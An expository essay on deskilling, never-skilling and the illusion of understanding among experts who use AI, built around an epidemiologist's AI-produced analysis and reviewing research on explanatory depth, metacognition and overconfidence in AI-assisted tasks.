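# Deskilling and the Illusion of Understanding When Experts Work with AI

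## What are deskilling and the illusion of understanding?

Deskilling is the loss of a skill a person already had, because a tool now does the work that kept it in practice. The illusion of understanding is a person's belief that they understand something better than they do. Both predate computers, but they have drawn fresh attention because AI systems now write code, analyse data and draft explanations at a level that used to require an expert, so people can produce expert-looking work on subjects they do not know. Researchers in medicine, education, philosophy and the study of work have studied these problems separately and often use the same word for different things.

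Suppose an epidemiologist with twenty years' experience, mostly in outbreak investigation, wants to know whether a blood-pressure drug prevents strokes. Her data follow patients for ten years, and doctors changed the dose at every visit based on the latest reading. She asks an AI system for a suitable analysis. It produces a marginal structural model, a method she has never used, with correct code and a clear, accurate page of explanation. The model weights each patient by one divided by the probability of the treatment they actually received, given their history, so a patient who had a one-in-four chance of receiving their treatment counts four times. When she presents the result, a student asks why she needed the weights at all, when she could have added blood pressure to an ordinary regression as another variable, and she cannot answer.

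(The drug prevents strokes partly by lowering blood pressure. A regression that holds blood pressure constant therefore removes part of the benefit. A regression that leaves it out makes the drug look worse than it is, because doctors gave more of it to patients at higher risk. Weighting deals with the difference in risk without removing the benefit. All this was on the AI's page, and she had read it and agreed with it.)

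Getting a correct output, knowing that it is correct, understanding why the method works, and believing that one understands it usually go together, but here they do not. She could confirm that the output is correct by running the code on simulated data with a known answer, and still be unable to help the student because she does not understand why the method works. Until the student spoke, she believed that she did. Experts sometimes presented analyses they did not understand before AI too, but usually a statistician had done the analysis and could take the student's question.

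Records of AI use do not capture the difference. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) discusses the Anthropic Economic Index, a dataset built from more than four million conversations with an AI assistant. Skilled professionals are heavily represented in it, and about 57% of use looks like collaboration rather than automation. The paper argues that such data track how people use the abilities they already have, but not whether they form new ones. The epidemiologist's session would correctly count as a skilled professional collaborating with a tool.

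### Understanding as ability

Mathematics is a good place to look for a definition, because there one can be certain that a statement is true and still not see why. Avigad (2026), in *Mathematical Understanding*, takes an example from the ancient mathematician Diophantus. The numbers 5 and 13 are each a sum of two squares (2² + 1² and 3² + 2²), and so is their product, 65 = 7² + 4². This always happens, and anyone can confirm it by multiplying out:

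(a² + b²)(c² + d²) = (ac − bd)² + (ad + bc)²

Every step is school algebra, but the right-hand side seems to come from nowhere. Another proof uses numbers of the form a + bi, where i is a square root of −1. Multiplying a + bi by a − bi gives a² + b², which mathematicians call the norm of a + bi. The norm of a product equals the product of the norms. Every sum of two squares is a norm, so the product of two such sums is also a norm, and therefore a sum of two squares, as the theorem states.

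Both proofs establish the same fact, but the one with norms also helps the reader find similar results. If i is replaced with a square root of −2, the norm becomes a² + 2b², so the product of two numbers of that form should also have that form, and it does. For example, 3 and 11 are both of that form, and their product, 33, is 5² + 2 × 2².

Avigad proposes that understanding consists in abilities of this kind. Understanding a proof includes being able to justify each step and to discover the proof and others like it. Someone who understands the concept of a group (a basic structure in algebra) can state the definition, recognise examples, tell different kinds apart and apply the theorems. So on this view, understanding comes in degrees, and the standard depends on context, since a specialist needs to be able to do more than a student.

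He argues this for mathematics, though he points to similar accounts in the philosophy of science. Extended to expert work in general, his account suggests that understanding is a grasp of how the parts of a subject depend on one another, and that a person shows it by explaining, predicting, spotting errors and handling new cases. The epidemiologist failed to explain, but she might still be able to do some of the others. She might predict what would happen if doctors always prescribed the drug above a certain reading. (Patients above it would have almost no chance of going untreated, so the rare untreated patient would receive an enormous weight.) She might notice an error if the output counted one patient four thousand times, or be able to tell whether her next study, on asthma inhalers, needs the same method. Because she might manage some of these and not others, it takes several questions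 to find out how large the gap in her understanding is.

On a rival view, abilities are only signs of understanding. Understanding something means grasping an explanation of it and seeing why the facts are related as they are, and the abilities follow from that. Avigad quotes the mathematician Henri Poincaré, who observed that most people want to know why the steps of a proof come in that order, not just that each one is correct. Avigad also reports Yacin Hamami and Rebecca Morris's view that understanding a proof requires seeing it as an instance of a rational plan.

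One argument for this view is that a student could memorise a good answer to every question the examiner is likely to ask, and so perform well without understanding anything. A defender of the ability account can reply that this student will fail on the first unrehearsed variation, so the fault lies with the examination. That seems right, but it leaves open whether two people who could handle exactly the same variations might still differ in what they understand. I doubt that any experiment could settle this. Avigad is closer to the rival view than the word "ability" suggests, since he wants a model of the reasoning that produces the behaviour, not just a catalogue of the behaviour.

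The dispute matters little in practice for people who work with AI, because others can tell whether someone grasps an explanation only by what that person does with it. Both views hold that feeling you have understood something is not enough. Avigad remarks that the proof with norms gives even seasoned experts a warm feeling, and the epidemiologist may well have had a similar feeling when reading the AI's page.

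### Losing a skill, never gaining it, and learning it wrong

The word "deskilling" comes from the study of industrial work, where people associate it most with Harry Braverman, an American metalworker who became a publisher. Adam Smith had already raised the underlying worry in 1776, when he wrote that a man who spends his life on a few simple operations loses the habit of exerting his understanding.

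Braverman (1974), in *Labor and Monopoly Capital*, showed how managers could deliberately cause such a loss. His central case is Frederick Taylor, the engineer who founded "scientific management". Machinists in Taylor's day relied on experience to weigh a dozen variables when cutting metal on a lathe, including the hardness of the metal, the shape of the tool and the depth of the cut. Taylor ran at least 30,000 tests over twenty-six years and condensed the results into a slide rule that gave the best combination for each step. After that, his machinists followed instructions. Braverman called this the separation of conception from execution, because managers did the planning and workers carried out the plan "without comprehension of the underlying technical reasoning or data". He thought the gap would widen as production drew on more science.

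The dictionary entry *de-skilling* treats the term as a summary of Braverman's central ideas. Jacobin's *A Half-Century of Harry Braverman’s Labor and Monopoly Capital* (2025) warns against reading him too simply, since he rejected the claim that capitalism steadily pushes workers into more menial tasks.

Braverman's account only partly fits the epidemiologist. She chose the tool herself, and nobody took her knowledge away to pay her less. He was also writing about whole trades. The same process harmed both the old machinist who stopped using his craft and the new one who never learned it, so Braverman had little need to distinguish between them.

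*AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, defines deskilling as the atrophy of a skill the learner once had, through sustained disuse. Each act of delegation may be sensible on its own, but the harm comes from many of them together. Medical writers use "never-skilling" to mean failing to acquire a skill because a tool did the work through which people learn it. They use "mis-skilling" to mean learning something wrong from a tool, by absorbing an error and reasoning with it afterwards.

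*AI In Dental Education* assigns never-skilling to people in training and deskilling to experienced clinicians, but never-skilling can also affect experienced clinicians. Greengrass (2026) points out in *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* that expertise is uneven, and a senior doctor is a novice when faced with an unfamiliar presentation. If AI supplies the diagnosis before the doctor has tried to work it out, the doctor may never learn what the case would have taught. Similarly, the epidemiologist has not lost a skill, because she never knew how to use these weights, and she won't learn if she keeps delegating them to AI.

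Someone who has badly lost a skill is hard to tell apart from someone who never had it, because both may give the same blank answer on a test without AI. Greengrass predicts that the person who lost the skill would learn it faster, because memory research has found that people relearn forgotten material more quickly than they learn new material. He has not yet tested this prediction on doctors who use AI.

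Many authors use "deskilling" more broadly than this. Germenis (2026), in *Ontological deskilling*, sorts accounts of deskilling among physicians into three groups, in which skills fade from disuse, AI distorts judgement, or doctors end up merely approving a machine's output. *Resume-ing Control* (2026), a study of recruiters who use generative AI, includes in its discussion of deskilling a team that ranked candidates badly because it had adopted an AI-written rubric without reviewing it. The recruiters failed to check the rubric, but the example doesn't show that they had lost the ability to write one.

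### Relying on a tool and judging oneself

Cognitive offloading means handing part of the mental work of a task to an external aid, such as a shopping list, a calculator or an AI system. It is not harmful in itself. *Position* (2026), an essay on AI as an extension of the mind, notes that people have always used artefacts to remember and calculate, and that this has usually reorganised mental work without causing a general decline. The essay's concern about generative AI is that people can now also offload explaining and weighing evidence, which they had to do themselves with earlier tools.

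Overreliance means accepting AI output that is wrong and that the person could or should have rejected. Accepting a correct answer without checking it is not overreliance, and neither is missing an error that nobody in that position could have caught. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, defines a related term, automation bias, as the tendency to accept automated recommendations while disregarding contradictory information. Acting on this tendency results in overreliance when the AI is wrong.

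Metacognition is monitoring and steering one's own thinking, including judging how well one knows something. Greengrass divides it into monitoring, such as sensing that the evidence is thin, and control, such as deciding to check again or to stop looking. Calibration is how closely people's estimates of their own performance match their actual results.

It always concerns a particular performance, and with AI there are at least two. One is the quality of the work a person produces with the tool. The other is unaided performance, which is how well the person does the task without it. The epidemiologist could be right that her analysis is good and still misjudge what she could do without help.

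### How the problems come apart

"Illusion of understanding" can also mean the mistaken belief that a machine understands. Users made this mistake in the 1960s when they credited simple pattern-matching programs with comprehension. From here on, the phrase refers only to a user's mistaken belief about their own understanding. The two mistakes are independent. Avigad intends his account to cover neural networks as well as people, so by his standard an AI system might understand marginal structural models very well, and the epidemiologist would still be wrong about how well she understands them.

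Small changes to her case distinguish the other problems. Suppose she tells the student, "I don't know why it works. I planted a known effect in simulated data, and the code recovered it." She is relying on correct output without understanding the method, but she has good grounds for her trust and doesn't think she understands more than she does. Suppose instead that the code leaves out blood pressure when calculating the weights, in a line she could easily have read. She knows the method is beyond her, but she has a deadline and submits the analysis anyway. This is overreliance, again without an illusion of understanding.

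Or suppose the AI gets the analysis right but the explanation wrong, and tells her that the weights make up for missing data. She repeats this to the student with complete confidence. The published result is sound, but she and the student are now both wrong about what the weights do.

She can also lose a skill and know it. Perhaps she used to write her own code for standard survival analyses, which estimate the time until an event such as a stroke. After three years of delegating this work, she can no longer do it, and she says so. She still understands the analysis well enough to explain what it does and catch a mistake in it.

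It is unclear how often people notice such a loss. *AI as Teammate* calls deskilling the most visible of the three failures of skill, because performance drops on assessments that once showed competence. *Investigating Writing Professionals' Relationships with Generative AI* (2026) cautions that professionals may not know how far their skills have decayed, and that they often play the decay down. These can both be true, because the drop is visible to anyone who can compare an earlier score with a new one, but in many professions nobody tests experts again after they qualify.

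Asking people what they understand is a poor substitute for testing them, especially when the aim is to detect an illusion of understanding. If a researcher had sent the epidemiologist a questionnaire the day before her talk, she would have reported that the AI had taught her a new method. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (Žnidarič, Štrumbelj and Machidon, 2026) covers 584 empirical papers. Only 21 of them concerned AI, and those 21 relied overwhelmingly on self-reports. Their participants were almost all adults or university students.

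## Why do people, experts included, misjudge what they understand?

The epidemiologist would have filled in that questionnaire honestly. People can't inspect their own understanding directly, so they infer it from signs that usually come with it, and she had several. The AI's page was easy to read and contained words like "regression" and "probability", which she had used for twenty years. She could get an answer to any further question in seconds, and she had a finished analysis on her screen.

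Each of these signs can appear without understanding. A page may be easy to read because it covers the hard step only briefly. Someone can know every word in an argument and still miss how it works. Being able to get an answer is different from knowing it. A finished analysis is evidence of a person's understanding only if they used that understanding to produce it.

*The Illusion of Depth of Understanding in Science* (Ylikoski, 2009) distinguishes understanding from the *sense of understanding*, the feeling of having grasped something. Ylikoski, much like Avigad, regards understanding itself as an ability. The feeling gives people the confidence to try things and helps them decide when to stop looking for more information, since complete knowledge of almost anything would take longer to acquire than it is worth. It only has to be right often enough for everyday purposes. People sometimes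 understand a thing without feeling that they do. The feeling can also come too early, and then they stop reading while a gap remains and have no reason to look for it.

Familiarity misleads people about physical skills too. Kardas and O'Brien (2018) found that people who repeatedly watched others perform a skill before trying it overestimated how well they could do it themselves. They also asked people about ways of learning, and 72% called watching others the most effective. Someone who repeatedly watches an AI system produce good analyses may likewise overestimate how well they could do the analysis themselves, though these experiments did not involve AI.

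### Rating, explaining and rating again

In the best-known experiments on misjudged understanding, described in 2002, Yale psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil found that people think they can explain how things work in much more detail than they can. They called this the *illusion of explanatory depth*.

Rozenblit and Keil first taught participants to rate their understanding from 1 to 7. Wilson's *Strength and Persistence of the Illusion of Explanatory Depth* describes the training, which used sample explanations of a crossbow to show what a 1, a 4 and a 7 looked like. According to *Understanding, fast and shallow*, participants then rated how well they understood 48 items, such as zippers and can openers, and wrote step-by-step explanations of four of them. After each explanation, they re-rated their initial understanding of the item.

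Next they answered a diagnostic question that required knowing the mechanism, and rated their understanding again. (In a later version of the experiment, described in their 2011 paper *Types of Cognitive Content and the Role of Relational Processing*, Silk-Eglit and Kurtz asked how pulling the handle of a hand pump makes air enter the chamber.) Finally, participants read a short expert explanation and rated their original understanding once more in light of it.

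The ratings fell after the written explanation and again after the diagnostic question, by about a point in total on the seven-point scale. Ylikoski reports that many participants were shocked by their own ignorance.

Asked how a zipper works, most people would write that the slider pushes two rows of teeth together and the teeth lock. That is true, but it adds little to what anyone can see. To explain the mechanism, they would have to say why the teeth hold firm when pulled sideways but separate easily when the slider moves down. Each tooth has a bump and a hollow, and it can slip in or out of its neighbours only at an angle. The slider bends the rows to create that angle, and a wedge inside it forces them apart on the way down. Participants may not notice that they are missing this part until they try to write it down.

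The first experiment had only 16 participants, all Yale students, but other researchers have found the same illusion in larger groups. Körner, Schütz and Petersen (2024), in *It doesn’t matter if you are in charge of the trees*, found it for devices in three preregistered studies with 607 participants. They mainly wanted to know whether power makes the illusion worse. Power made people more overconfident in general but had only a small effect on the illusion, which suggests that general overconfidence and the illusion are at least partly separate.

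Rozenblit and Keil had already argued this on other grounds. They collected similar ratings for facts such as national capitals, procedures such as cooking pasta, and stories such as film plots, and these ratings fell little or not at all. If people simply overrated everything about themselves, they should have overrated these as well.

### Why mechanisms are harder to judge than facts

People can check whether they know a fact, such as the capital of Peru, by trying to recall it. They can check whether they know how to cook pasta by running through the steps until they reach a plate of pasta. An explanation has no such obvious end. Before writing one, people don't know how many steps a complete explanation would have, so they can't tell how many they have missed.

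People also get little practice at explaining how things work. Adults recall facts and follow procedures every day, so they find out how good they are at both, but a person can use zippers for forty years without being asked how a zipper works. With no failed explanations to remember, people have little reason to rate their understanding low.

Rozenblit and Keil suggested two further causes, which Ylikoski summarises. People may mistake what they can see in an object for something they know from memory. Someone looking at a bicycle can follow the chain from the pedals to the back wheel, and may not realise how much of this they would get wrong without the bicycle in front of them. People may also confuse one level of explanation with the next. When a driver learns that brakes work by pressing pads against a disc, the satisfaction may make them think they also know how the pressure gets from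 the pedal to the pads.

All of this applies to the epidemiologist, who judged her understanding with the page open in front of her. She understood what the weights were for, which is the upper level of the explanation, and mistook this for understanding why they work. Nobody had yet asked her to explain them, and since the method was new to her, she could not have known what a full explanation would include.

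### What the fall in ratings measures

Ratings may fall because participants interpret the question differently the second time, so a fall does not prove that the first rating was wrong. Silk-Eglit and Kurtz suspected that people first rate how well they know what a device does, and rate how well they know its workings only after writing an explanation. They had 83 undergraduates rate 15 objects and then explain two, a zipper and a hand pump. Some were asked how well they understood each object, as in the original instructions, while others were told to rate their knowledge of its physical workings. The more specific instructions eliminated the fall for the pump and reduced it for the zipper.

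*Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* gives an everyday example of the same confusion. A person trying to connect a phone to a Bluetooth speaker asks "How does this work?" and wants to know which button to press. An answer about short-range radio waves would not help.

This result changes the explanation for these misjudgments but largely leaves the problem in place. Outside a laboratory, nobody supplies the specific instructions, so people ask themselves whether they understand something and answer with what they know about its use. If the epidemiologist had asked herself the night before why weighting works where an extra variable in the regression would not, she might well have found the gap before the student did.

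Wilson discusses another rival explanation, regression to the mean. Extreme ratings tend to move towards the average when people rate again, because the first ratings contained some error. But this should push low ratings up as well as high ratings down, so the group's average should stay about the same unless the researchers had picked items that participants had rated highly. It also doesn't obviously explain why ratings would fall for zippers but hold steady for cooking pasta.

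*Broad effects of shallow understanding* (Meyers et al., 2023) reports three preregistered experiments in which explaining one thing also lowered people's ratings of their understanding of unrelated things. Wilson had participants explain six devices and rate twelve, and ratings fell even more for the six they had not explained than for the six they had. In a second experiment, part of the drop remained a week later, even for devices that were new to the participants.

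These people cannot have discovered particular gaps in their knowledge of devices they had not tried to explain. They may have sensibly concluded that they had been overrating themselves in general, or they may just have become more cautious with the scale. Researchers cannot tell which from ratings alone. They also have to test what people know, as Rebecca Lawson did in 2006 with bicycles. Her participants made serious mistakes about an object they had seen all their lives, such as putting the chain around both wheels.

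Meyers and colleagues also had some participants copy out a ready-made explanation instead of writing their own. According to Wilson, the copyists' ratings also fell, but by less. People who get explanations from an AI system are more like the copyists than those who wrote their own, so they are less likely to notice gaps in their understanding.

### Confidence from searching

Access to answers can raise people's opinion of their own knowledge, even on subjects they have not looked up. Matthew Fisher, Mariel Goddu and Frank Keil reported nine experiments on this in 2015. In the basic version, one group searched the internet for explanations, such as how a zipper works, while another group answered the same questions without searching. Both groups then rated how well they could explain things in unrelated areas, such as the weather and American history. Those who had searched gave themselves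 higher ratings.

The extra confidence seems to come from searching, rather than from the content people read or their pleasure at finding good answers. Fisher and his colleagues gave a comparison group the same explanations to read without searching, and the searchers still rated their explanatory ability higher. They did so even when their searches turned up nothing useful. *Understanding why searching the internet inflates confidence in explanatory ability* (Eliseev and Marsh, 2023) replicated the central result in four experiments, in which participants rated their explanatory ability higher after searching for explanations than after only reading them.

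These participants may not have made a mistake. With a browser open, they might reasonably have counted what they could look up when a researcher asked how well they could explain tornadoes. Fisher and his colleagues tried to rule this out by showing participants pictures of brains with different amounts of activity and asking which one resembled their own brain while answering such questions. People who had searched chose more active brains. The question is odd because few people know what their brain activity looks like, but it is hard to interpret as a question about the internet.

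The same objection is weaker against Rozenblit and Keil's experiments. A participant who gave themselves a 5 because they could always look up the explanation would have no reason to be shocked when they failed to write it down from memory.

Even if some participants did mean "I could find out", counting access as knowledge causes trouble later. It isn't an error if they only want to use the answer, but it becomes one if it leads them to agree to teach the subject or take questions from an audience.

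### Experts in their own field

These experiments mostly used students or volunteers from the general public, and most of the questions were about household devices. Experts could plausibly be better at judging themselves, because they have explained their subject more often and more people have corrected them. They could also be worse, because everything in their subject feels familiar.

In *The Curse of Expertise* (2016), Fisher and Keil found that more educated participants judged fairly accurately how well they could explain topics they were merely familiar with. But when educated people rated topics from the subject they had studied at college, they overrated their ability to explain them, and were surprised when they tried to write the explanations out. Fisher and Keil concluded that participants had not realized how much detail they had forgotten since their studies.

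An "expert" in this research is someone with a degree in the subject, who may not have used it for years. The finding probably applies best to the parts of a field that a working specialist once studied but has not needed since. An epidemiologist who teaches survival analysis every autumn is regularly reminded of what she can and cannot explain about it. But if she last thought about its derivation as a student, she may mistake her memory of understanding it for understanding it now. Lawson's results with bicycles suggest the same, since experts made fewer mistakes than other people but still made some.

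Ylikoski argues that research scientists should also be prone to the illusion, in some ways more so than the participants in these experiments. The participants eventually read a correct explanation, but a scientist working on an open question has none to compare with their own. Journals have detailed rules for reporting data and methods but none for explanations, which authors put in the discussion section and often leave vague. Scientists also depend on colleagues in other specialities. They cannot feel whether a colleague understands something and seldom know enough to test it, so they go by reputation.

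He offers these as hypotheses and has no measurements of scientists to support them. Counting every incomplete explanation as an illusion would also be unfair. Heck (2026) points out in *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding* that scientific explanations are always incomplete, and a scientist who treats hers as provisional need not be deceiving herself about it.

### What AI adds

A reader who struggles with a textbook chapter on weighting learns that they lack something the author took for granted. An AI system can rewrite the same passage, using the reader's own study as the example, until the reader finds it easy. The reader may now understand it, or the new version may leave out what was hard, and the reader has fewer ways of telling which. The same danger exists with human teachers. *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding* notes that learners seem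 particularly likely to overestimate their understanding when someone is explaining things to them.

Mark Steyvers and colleagues published experiments in 2025 on the length of AI explanations. According to *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026), a review of research on AI and self-assessment, the 301 participants were more confident in an AI system's answers when the explanations were longer, but they were no better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. Length works here as a sign of expertise, and a language model can easily produce long explanations.

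Koch suggests that long, fluent explanations may also raise people's opinion of their own understanding, because people find it hard to tell whether they have understood an explanation or merely read a fluent one. This is plausible, but the experiments don't establish it. Steyvers and colleagues measured confidence in the AI's answers, and a person can trust an answer completely while knowing that they don't understand it. Rozenblit and Keil's procedure could test Koch's suggestion directly. People would read an AI's explanation, rate their understanding, put the explanation away, write out the mechanism and rate themselves again. If they had learned the mechanism, their ratings should not fall.

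A 2025 experiment by Jingshu Li and colleagues comes closer to self-assessment because it measured people's confidence in their own judgements. Koch reports that participants' self-confidence moved towards the level of confidence the AI expressed, and that the shift persisted after they stopped using it. Feedback during the task reduced the effect but did not eliminate it. So working with an AI that expresses high confidence can make people surer of their own judgement without making them any better at the task. The experiment measured confidence in particular decisions, though, not in the ability to explain a subject. An experienced doctor, for example, can be rightly sure of a diagnosis but struggle to explain which signs pointed to it.

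AI explanations can also make people's self-assessment more accurate. Koch cites work by Moritz von Zahn and colleagues in which this happened when people could see where their own reasoning differed from the model's. The epidemiologist had no chance to make that comparison in her session. If the AI had first asked how she would deal with blood pressure, she might have proposed adding it to the regression, and the AI could then have shown her why that fails. She would then have worked through the student's question a week before the student asked it, and known that her first answer was wrong.

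The finished product may mislead people more than the explanation does. Koch proposes that people judge themselves partly by the quality of what they produce, which AI can improve much faster than it improves their understanding. Before AI, this was reasonable because a novice's essay usually showed the writer's inexperience. The most direct evidence on whether people still judge themselves this way comes from experiments in which participants estimate their own test scores after working with AI.

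### Knowing things through other people

In 2016, Steven Sloman and Nathaniel Rabb proposed a different account of the illusion, in which people do not sharply separate what they know from what others around them know. They tested this by describing natural phenomena that they had made up, so no participant could have known how the phenomena worked. Wilson reports that participants rated their own understanding higher when the description added that scientists understood the phenomenon and that the explanation was easy to obtain.

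Researchers call this the *community of knowledge*. In Wilson's example, almost everyone says they know that humans need oxygen to live, but only a small fraction could say why, and in ordinary conversation the difference rarely matters.

This suggests a defence of the epidemiologist, who perhaps doesn't need to understand marginal structural models because statisticians do. Everyone has to rely on what others know, including scientists. Keil (2010), in *The Feasibility of Folk Science*, accepts that professional scientists may have explanatory gaps much like those of laypeople, and credits the success of science to the ways they learn to draw on each other's understanding.

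That is a good argument against expecting people to understand everything they use, and it defends her use of the method. But she still misjudged her own understanding. Relying on others works best when people know they are doing it. A patient will ask before changing the dose of a drug if they know that the doctor understands it and they don't, but may not ask if they believe they understand it. Wilson notes that the illusion can lead people to turn down expert advice, which cuts them off from the knowledge that made them feel informed.

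AI may make this mistake easier to make. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* predicts that illusions of understanding will grow as outside information becomes easier to get, and suggests that they could be worse when people overestimate what a source knows or mistake a shallow explanation for a deep one. Help from a person also leaves reminders that someone else contributed, and these are missing with AI. To get a statistician's help, the epidemiologist would have had to arrange a meeting and put a second name on the paper. The AI gave her the code within a minute of her request, and hers was the only name on the slides.

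## How well do people judge their own performance when they use AI?

Someone who has finished work with AI can misjudge how good the work is, how much time the AI saved, or how well they understand it. A person can make one of these errors without the others. The epidemiologist, for example, judged her analysis correctly but misjudged how well she understood it. In most of the experiments, researchers asked people to estimate a score, and in one well-known trial they asked software developers about their speed. Researchers have done much less to measure how well people judge their own understanding after working with AI.

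### Bias and sensitivity

*Bias* is the average estimated score minus the average actual score. If a group takes a 20-question test, scores 12 on average but guesses 15 on average, its bias is +3. If half the group guessed three points too high and the other half three points too low, the bias would be zero even though everyone misjudged their score.

*Sensitivity* is whether people are more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones. Suppose someone answers five questions and rates her confidence in each from 0 to 100. She gives 90, 80 and 60 to the three answers she got right, and 70 and 50 to the two she got wrong. If we pair each right answer with each wrong one, the right answer has the higher rating in five of the six pairs. (The exception is 60 against 70.) A tie would count as half. Researchers call this proportion, here about 0.83, the AUC, for "area under the curve".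 It is 1 for someone who is always more confident when right, and about 0.5 for someone whose confidence is unrelated to being right.

A person can do well on one measure and badly on the other. Suppose Anna and Ben each get 12 out of 20. Anna guesses that she got 19, so her bias is +7. But she rated her confidence at 99 for every right answer and 95 for every wrong one, so her AUC is 1. If she rechecks the eight answers she was least sure of, she will find all eight wrong ones. Ben guesses 12, so his bias is zero. But he gave every answer the same confidence, so his AUC is 0.5 and his ratings don't help him find which eight answers are wrong.

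### Guessing a test score

In the first study of *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024), 246 American adults recruited online worked through 20 logical reasoning problems from the Law School Admission Test. Each problem appeared beside a ChatGPT window running GPT-4o, and participants had to send it at least one message before answering. They rated their confidence in each answer, and at the end they estimated how many they had got right using the AI.

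Participants who used ChatGPT averaged 13.0, compared with 9.5 for the 3,543 people who worked on the same problems without AI in an earlier study by Jansen and colleagues. But the participants with ChatGPT thought they had scored 16.5 on average, and nobody in the study scored above 16.

Participants may have overestimated their own scores partly because they overestimated ChatGPT. About 59% described relying on it heavily, typically by pasting in the question and accepting the answer. They guessed afterwards that ChatGPT alone would have solved 17.7 of the problems, but it averaged 13.7. Someone who mostly submits ChatGPT's answers and overestimates its score by four points will overestimate their own score by about the same amount, even if they don't overrate their own ability.

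The second study, with 452 participants, offered a small payment for accurate guesses. It also included a new group who worked without AI, so the researchers no longer had to rely on Jansen's sample for comparison.

| Group | Actual score | Guessed score | Bias | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1, with AI | 13.0 | 16.5 | +3.5 | 0.62 |
| Study 2, with AI | 13.3 | 17.1 | +3.8 | 0.62 |
| Study 2, without AI | 9.7 | 13.6 | +3.9 | 0.61 |

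In the second study, people overestimated their scores by almost four points whether or not they used AI. AI raised actual and estimated scores by about the same amount, so the error stayed about the same. In the first study, AI had seemed to double the overestimation, but the comparison was with people who had taken the test in a different study and weren't paid for accuracy. The second comparison is fairer, and it doesn't support the headline of Aalto University's press release about the research, *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*.

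Both groups were equally poor at judging which of their answers were right. In the first study, participants' confidence averaged 82 on right answers and 77 on wrong ones, a difference too small to use in deciding which of the AI's answers to recheck.

People also sometimes underestimate their performance. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), 704 participants predicted how many of six items they would solve on a final test. All five groups guessed too low on average, by 0.93 items in the group without AI and 0.53 in the group that had AI and no further support. The groups did not differ significantly in bias or sensitivity. The test's difficulty may explain why participants guessed too low rather than too high, since people tend to overestimate their scores on hard tests and underestimate them on easy ones. In both experiments, access to AI made no clear difference to how well people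 judged their scores.

None of these participants took part as experts. A lawyer who uses AI to draft contracts gets corrections from colleagues and opposing counsel. Those corrections might make her a better judge of her own work than someone who works through 20 unfamiliar puzzles in under an hour. But they might help her less than she thinks if most of them concern work she did before she had the AI.

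### People who know more about AI

Fernandes and colleagues gave participants a 31-item questionnaire on AI literacy and found that those who rated their technical understanding of AI higher overestimated their AI-assisted scores slightly more. The correlation was weak, at 0.21 in the first study and 0.20 in the second. In the second study, these participants were also slightly worse at telling their right answers from their wrong ones.

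Robin Welsch, one of the researchers, called this "a very striking effect" in the press release. The direction is surprising, but a correlation of 0.2 means that differences in reported technical knowledge account for about 4% of the variation in overestimation. Participants also rated their own AI knowledge. People who tend to overrate themselves will report more knowledge and guess a higher test score, so the correlation might appear even if real knowledge of AI made no difference. The researchers acknowledge this problem, and solving it would require testing what participants knew about AI instead of asking them. The safer reading is that the experiments give no sign that AI literacy protects people from overestimating their results.

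### The Dunning-Kruger effect

In 1999 the psychologists Justin Kruger and David Dunning reported that people who did worst on a test overestimated themselves the most. According to *Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did* (2026), those in the bottom quarter placed themselves at the 62nd percentile on average, about 50 points too high. People at the top slightly underestimated their standing. Kruger and Dunning argued that doing a task well takes the same skills as recognising that one has done it well. Someone who can't tell a valid argument from an invalid one will choose wrong answers and fail to see that they are wrong.

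Critics such as Gilles Gignac and Marcin Zajenkowski argue that much of the Dunning-Kruger effect may be a statistical artefact. If nobody who takes a 20-question test has any idea how they did, and everyone guesses 13, those who scored 7 overestimate by six points and those who scored 17 underestimate by four. A graph of these results would look like the Dunning-Kruger effect, although everyone knows equally little about their own performance. Luck exaggerates the pattern because the lowest scorers include some people who had a bad day, and they will guess too high if they guess from their usual ability.

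Fernandes and colleagues point out that other researchers have found the effect again in large samples. That doesn't settle the matter, because the artefact would appear in large samples too. They therefore also fitted a statistical model, in which the share of questions a person thinks they got right is

Φ((θ + b) / σ)

Here θ is the person's skill, and Φ is a standard function that turns any number into a share between 0 and 1 (zero becomes a half). The group's bias, b, raises everyone's guess, and σ sets how closely guesses follow skill. When σ is 1, guesses follow skill closely apart from the bias. When σ is larger, guesses move towards the middle, so weak performers guess much too high but strong performers do not. The researchers counted the Dunning-Kruger effect as present if b was above 0 and σ was above 1.

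Without AI, σ was 1.78 in Jansen's data and 1.53 in the second study. With AI, it was 1.01 and 1.13. The researchers could not distinguish either of the values with AI from 1, so they concluded that the effect had disappeared.

Low scorers still overestimated themselves more than high scorers did, so "disappeared" is too strong if it means that both groups now made the same error. With the second study's values, someone with the skill to get 5 right without AI would guess about 10, and someone with the skill to get 15 right would guess about 16 or 17. The weaker person's error is therefore about four points larger, or about two points larger with the values for the AI group. In the first study's raw scores, the lowest group of AI users overestimated by 4.5 points and the highest by 1.7. Part of that difference is unavoidable, because a person who scored 16 can overestimate by at most four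 points.

If the steep pattern without AI could be an artefact, the flatter pattern with AI isn't good evidence that AI gave unskilled people more insight. The model's σ can't show that unskilled people have worse insight than skilled people, because it has one value for the whole group. A high σ shows only that people's guesses follow their skill loosely. The AUC, which doesn't depend on comparing weak and strong performers, was the same with and without AI.

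A simpler explanation is also possible: most participants submitted ChatGPT's answers, so their scores bunched around 14, and few scored low enough to overestimate by ten points. Fernandes and colleagues accept that AI may have made participants "equally skilled yet unaware of their performance". A low score with AI can also come from overruling the AI when it was right, so it means something different from a low score without AI. To find out whether unskilled people are the worst judges of their AI-assisted work, researchers would have to measure each person's skill without AI first, and then how well they judge their work with it.

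### Koch's four variables

Koch thinks the Dunning-Kruger effect is the wrong starting point because it involves only ability and self-assessment. He argues that researchers studying AI use need to track output quality, understanding, self-assessment and calibration. He uses the term *AI-mediated metacognitive decoupling* for cases where people's self-assessment rises with the quality of their output instead of their understanding, and their calibration gets worse or fails to improve.

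Suppose AI raises the quality of someone's analyses from 50 to 90 out of 100 and her understanding from 50 to 55. If she now rates herself at 90, she is right about her work but overrates her understanding by 35 points. Whether her calibration has got worse depends on which of the two she was rating. Koch's account is most convincing when people rate one and draw conclusions about the other, as the epidemiologist did when she took a good analysis as a sign that she could explain it.

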